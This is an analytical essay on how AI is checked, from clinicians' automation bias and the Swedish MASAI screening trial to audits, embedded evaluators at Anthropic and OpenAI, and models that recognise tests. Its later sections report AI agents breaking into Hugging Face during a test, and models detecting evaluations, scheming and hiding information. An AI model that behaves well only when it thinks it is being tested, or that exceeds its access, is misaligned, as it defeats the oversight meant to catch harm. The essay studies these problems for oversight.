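If clinicians reliably notice when a device is wrong, weak evidence about the device matters less. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

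| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Suppose an AI makes a wrong suggestion in one case in ten. If these radiologists were wrong no more often in those cases than in the others, the AI and the radiologist would both be wrong in 1.8% of all cases. At the error rate in the experiment, both would be wrong in more than 5%. The inexperienced radiologists and the AI would both be wrong in 8%, so these radiologists would catch only a fifth of the AI's mistakes.

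The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. No patient was at risk, wrong suggestions were common, and the researchers made them up, so these suggestions may not resemble a real model's mistakes. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the difference could come from harder pictures.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems and asked for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that showed what the biased model had relied on did not significantly help, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians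 are therefore not much of a safeguard against a flawed model, even when they can see an explanation of its advice.

Clinicians may also lose skill when they use these devices. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors get worse at working without the device as the hospital comes to depend on it, and a test before sale could not detect this.

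### One radiologist instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in a real screening programme, with much better results. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard reading or to one supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system.

Transpara, an AI system, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest, so the AI replaced many of the second readings. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

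The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some grow quickly after the screening, but others were already visible and the readers missed them. Counting interval cancers takes about two years but is far more informative than measuring accuracy on stored images, because the count includes cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

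| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the interval-cancer rate was 12% lower. The lower cancer rate could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. But the researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result met that limit. False alarms occurred in 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without it.

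Automation bias evidently didn't cancel the benefit. One possible explanation is that two radiologists have similar training and tend to overlook the same tumours, while the AI overlooks different ones. Pairing a radiologist with the AI would then work like pairing a code reader with a tester in the signalling experiment. The AI also directed the second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.

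Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms. Of the 76 extra cases, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and doctors can't reliably tell which of those would have become dangerous. The lower number of interval cancers is encouraging, but further screening rounds will show more clearly how many of the extra diagnoses were useful.

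Hospitals elsewhere might not get the same result. MASAI tested one version of Transpara with experienced radiologists in one country's screening programme. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to replace. If the maker retrains the model, tests on stored mammograms can show within weeks whether it still finds known tumours, but it takes another two years of follow-up to learn how many cancers the new version and its radiologists miss together.

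## Do these methods work for general-purpose AI models?

The Swedish researchers could test Transpara because it does one task and missed cancers are usually discovered later. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract, answer a medical question or work for hours writing and running its own programs. No authority certifies these models. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but no notified body has to approve them before release. Several researchers have proposed borrowing checks from aviation and medicine instead of inventing new ones.

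### The case for borrowing

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit that a company can run on its own AI system before releasing it. They drew on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit uses failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure. It also uses a design history file, which medical device makers keep as a record of how they designed a device. The auditors settle the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and then weigh the remaining risks.

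The paper's two hypothetical examples are a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. Each has a single purpose, so auditors can work out who might be harmed and how. The auditors are company employees, so they are independent of the developers but not of the company.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used the FDA as a model for stronger outside control. It recommended that developers of large models prove the models' safety to a regulator at set points, including before release. The regulator would examine important evidence itself and charge the industry fees to pay for the work. This would shift the burden of proof to developers. The maker of an infusion pump has to show that the pump is safe enough before selling it, while outsiders who worry about a new AI model usually have to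 find the problem after release.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit, and level 4 is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

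These audit levels describe how far a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion. Unlike aviation's levels A to E, they do not depend on the harm a failure could do. They are useful because a two-day visit and a year of full access can both end in a report called an "independent audit". But a level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company meets a weak standard.

### Checking a model against what?

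Everything the FDA reviews about a pump depends on its intended use, and engineers can divide the runway network's operational design domain into boxes. Nobody can list the uses and operating conditions of a general-purpose model in the same way. Its behaviour may depend on the subject, the language, the user's purpose, the tools it can use and the length of the task, and users invent new tasks after release.

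One way round this is to certify the application. If an airline uses a language model only to sort maintenance reports, it can define the kinds of report, collect a test set and measure the errors. The FAA already approves software only as part of a particular product. Certifying the application works well for ordinary mistakes, but some dangers exist wherever the model is used, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computers to finish a task. For these, an auditor has to show that the model will not do them in any setting. This resembles showing innocuity, the absence of harmful unintended behaviour, which is already hard for a small network.

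Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers use terms from safety engineering without the methods behind them. She also argued that developers need to define an operational design domain before they can assess risk properly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies and some safety groups of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing established methods and terms with vague ones and setting their own limits for acceptable risk.

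A recent case supports part of this criticism. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes reports on the risks of its models. One risk is that the models speed up AI research dangerously, and Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement had no formal consequence, because Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. Medical device makers also set their own limits for acceptable risk, but a reviewer can reject their reasoning and keep the device off the market.

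Despite the criticism, it is useful to list hazards, keep records and have someone else check them, even for a model with no fixed domain. But such an audit supports a narrower conclusion, such as "the company did the tests it described". Calling that conclusion "assurance" encourages people to think the audit found the model safe.

### Models that change, and harm before release

Updates cause a second difficulty. If a company releases a new version every two months, it will have released two more by the time a four-month audit of one version ends. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even for self-driving cars, retraining can mean repeating most of the testing.

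Auditors can respond by assessing the company, much as a notified body audits a device maker's quality system. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that the four companies were using internally, instead of judging one product. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable, and the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This approach remains useful when a model changes, but only if good practice at the company leads to safe models. Nobody has measured that link for AI companies or for DO-178C, and AI companies don't have a safety record comparable to aviation's.

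Certifying an AI model before it is sold can also come too late. An airliner carries no paying passengers until an authority has certified it, but AI companies use their models for their own work long before selling them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the incident arose much earlier in development than the final version, which outsiders usually test. Apollo evaluates AI models and was seeking work of this kind, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a test of the finished product cannot prevent harm during development.

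Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. Those tests still mostly concern the model. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model is running. An outsider can check that only by seeing how the company works.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

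In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary pledges include independent assessment.

The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article that carried a Reuters report. They feared trade secrets would reach rivals. One idea under discussion was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work.

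Anthropic announced its arrangement ten days later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six team members have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

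Only METR has these terms. Anthropic's lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Organizations in an intermediate tier would get less access than METR but could publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the terms at length, shows how much they differ:

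- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether they do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on further agreement.
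- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as their developers intend. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was central to Amodei's original proposal.

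### Can they stop anything?

Aviation designees and European notified bodies offer a useful comparison.

| | FAA designee | EU notified body | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Requirements, code and tests, often as an employee of the maker | The quality system and technical file, with unannounced visits | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exclusions | A separate agreed scope for each |
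| Payment | Usually a salary from the maker | A fee from the maker | No pay, but free use of models | METR takes no pay |
| Publication | Reports to the FAA, not the public | Issues certificates but keeps most of its assessment confidential | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and some further limits |
| Power to stop a release | Can withhold a finding that the maker needs | Can refuse a certificate that the maker needs | None | None |

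The AI evaluators can publish their findings but, unlike designees and notified bodies, cannot stop a release. Designees and notified bodies rarely publish their reasons for holding up a product. METR, like the consultant who recommended a safety device for the Therac-25, can only give advice, though it can publish that advice.

Publishing a review can lead a company to correct its reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR released the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly, though the company could have refused.

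Redactions weaken this power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a separate team at Anthropic from August to October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, which held about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*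 (2026).

Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to keep the details from the public. Aviation has trade secrets too, and deals with them by letting the authority read the evidence and publish its decision. Readers of METR's report have no such authority to rely on, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

### Who chooses the evaluators?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that trust in METR would be misplaced because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR discloses the social ties. They matter, but METR has still published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed, including that the public risk report "overall understates" how fast the company was accelerating (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group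 says*).

The last objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss. An AI company can choose its evaluator and then end the arrangement without losing permission to sell anything. A device maker also chooses its notified body, but it cannot sell a higher-risk device without a certificate from one.

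Financial arrangements also differ among Anthropic's evaluators. METR relies on donations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on safeguards. EU law would not let a notified body enter such an arrangement with a device maker, because the body would later be judging its own work.

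At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

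Boeing's designees worked under a similar restriction until Congress gave them FAA advisers they could speak to directly. OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A pilot project can reasonably begin with limits, but this restriction removes the easiest way for an employee to tell an assessor where to look.

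Even with full access, a few people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and used AI agents for much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The reviewing agents may also miss the same things as the models they examine, since different models often share errors.

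### What if the model recognises the test?

Certification of aircraft and medical devices assumes that a product will behave in use as it did in testing. This assumption was too obvious to need stating, since a device such as an altimeter works the same way whether a tester or a pilot is reading it.

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software used clues such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during the test. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and an inspector with the source code could in principle have found it. A language model can also learn to recognise tests, but it can do so from its training data without anyone intending it. An inspector could not find this behaviour by reading source code, because it would be encoded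 in the model's weights.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety document from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was testing it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). Good scores are weaker evidence when a model recognises more of the tests.

Suppose auditors give a model 3,000 chances to misbehave and it never does. By the 3/*n* rule, they can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 such situations. If the model recognises some of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others count:

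| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Limit on misbehaviour in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Auditors cannot simply correct for this, because they don't know what share of the tests the model recognises. They can count the cases in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise others without mentioning it. The tests that give a model the strongest incentive to misbehave also tend to be the most contrived, and therefore the easiest to recognise.

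At least some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained the o3 model not to hide or distort relevant information, and its rate of doing so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the result. The full paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), found causal evidence that models did this less because they were aware of being tested. An auditor could not tell from the two percentages alone how much of the improvement would persist outside the test.

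### Realistic tests, real use and internal activity

The obvious response is to make tests look more like real work. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Petri is a tool in which one AI model tests another in staged scenarios and a third scores the results. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* describes a Petri add-on that uses the instructions and surrounding software from real products. Auditors could also replay recorded tasks with a new model.

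But more realistic tests can also be more dangerous. The most convincing test of whether an agent would attack a real computer gives it access to real computers, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. An auditor therefore has to ask both how realistic a test is and how the company keeps it contained.

Companies can also monitor models in real use after release, where there is no test for the model to detect. Monitoring also covers far more conversations than testing. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, 3,000 tests have only a 0.3% chance of showing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases daily, and a monitor that caught half of them would find 50, though each may already have harmed someone.

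Embedded evaluators are also poorly placed to check this evidence. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so it has to rely largely on reports from Anthropic's monitoring staff about how the public uses the models. METR can see much more of how models behave inside the company. Apollo's work at OpenAI similarly covers internal use.

The remaining option is to look inside the model for patterns of activity that appear when it treats a situation as a test, suppress those patterns, and run the test again. When Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. If behaviour worsens, the original score was too favourable. If it stays the same, the model may be behaving well for reasons other than being tested, or the researchers may have missed some of the relevant patterns.

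To run this experiment, an auditor needs the model's weights or company staff who will run it under the auditor's direction. The chat window that customers use is not enough. Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for competitors, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the assessment really needs them. If a model recognises most of its tests, the auditor's ability to learn how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test could depend on that approval.
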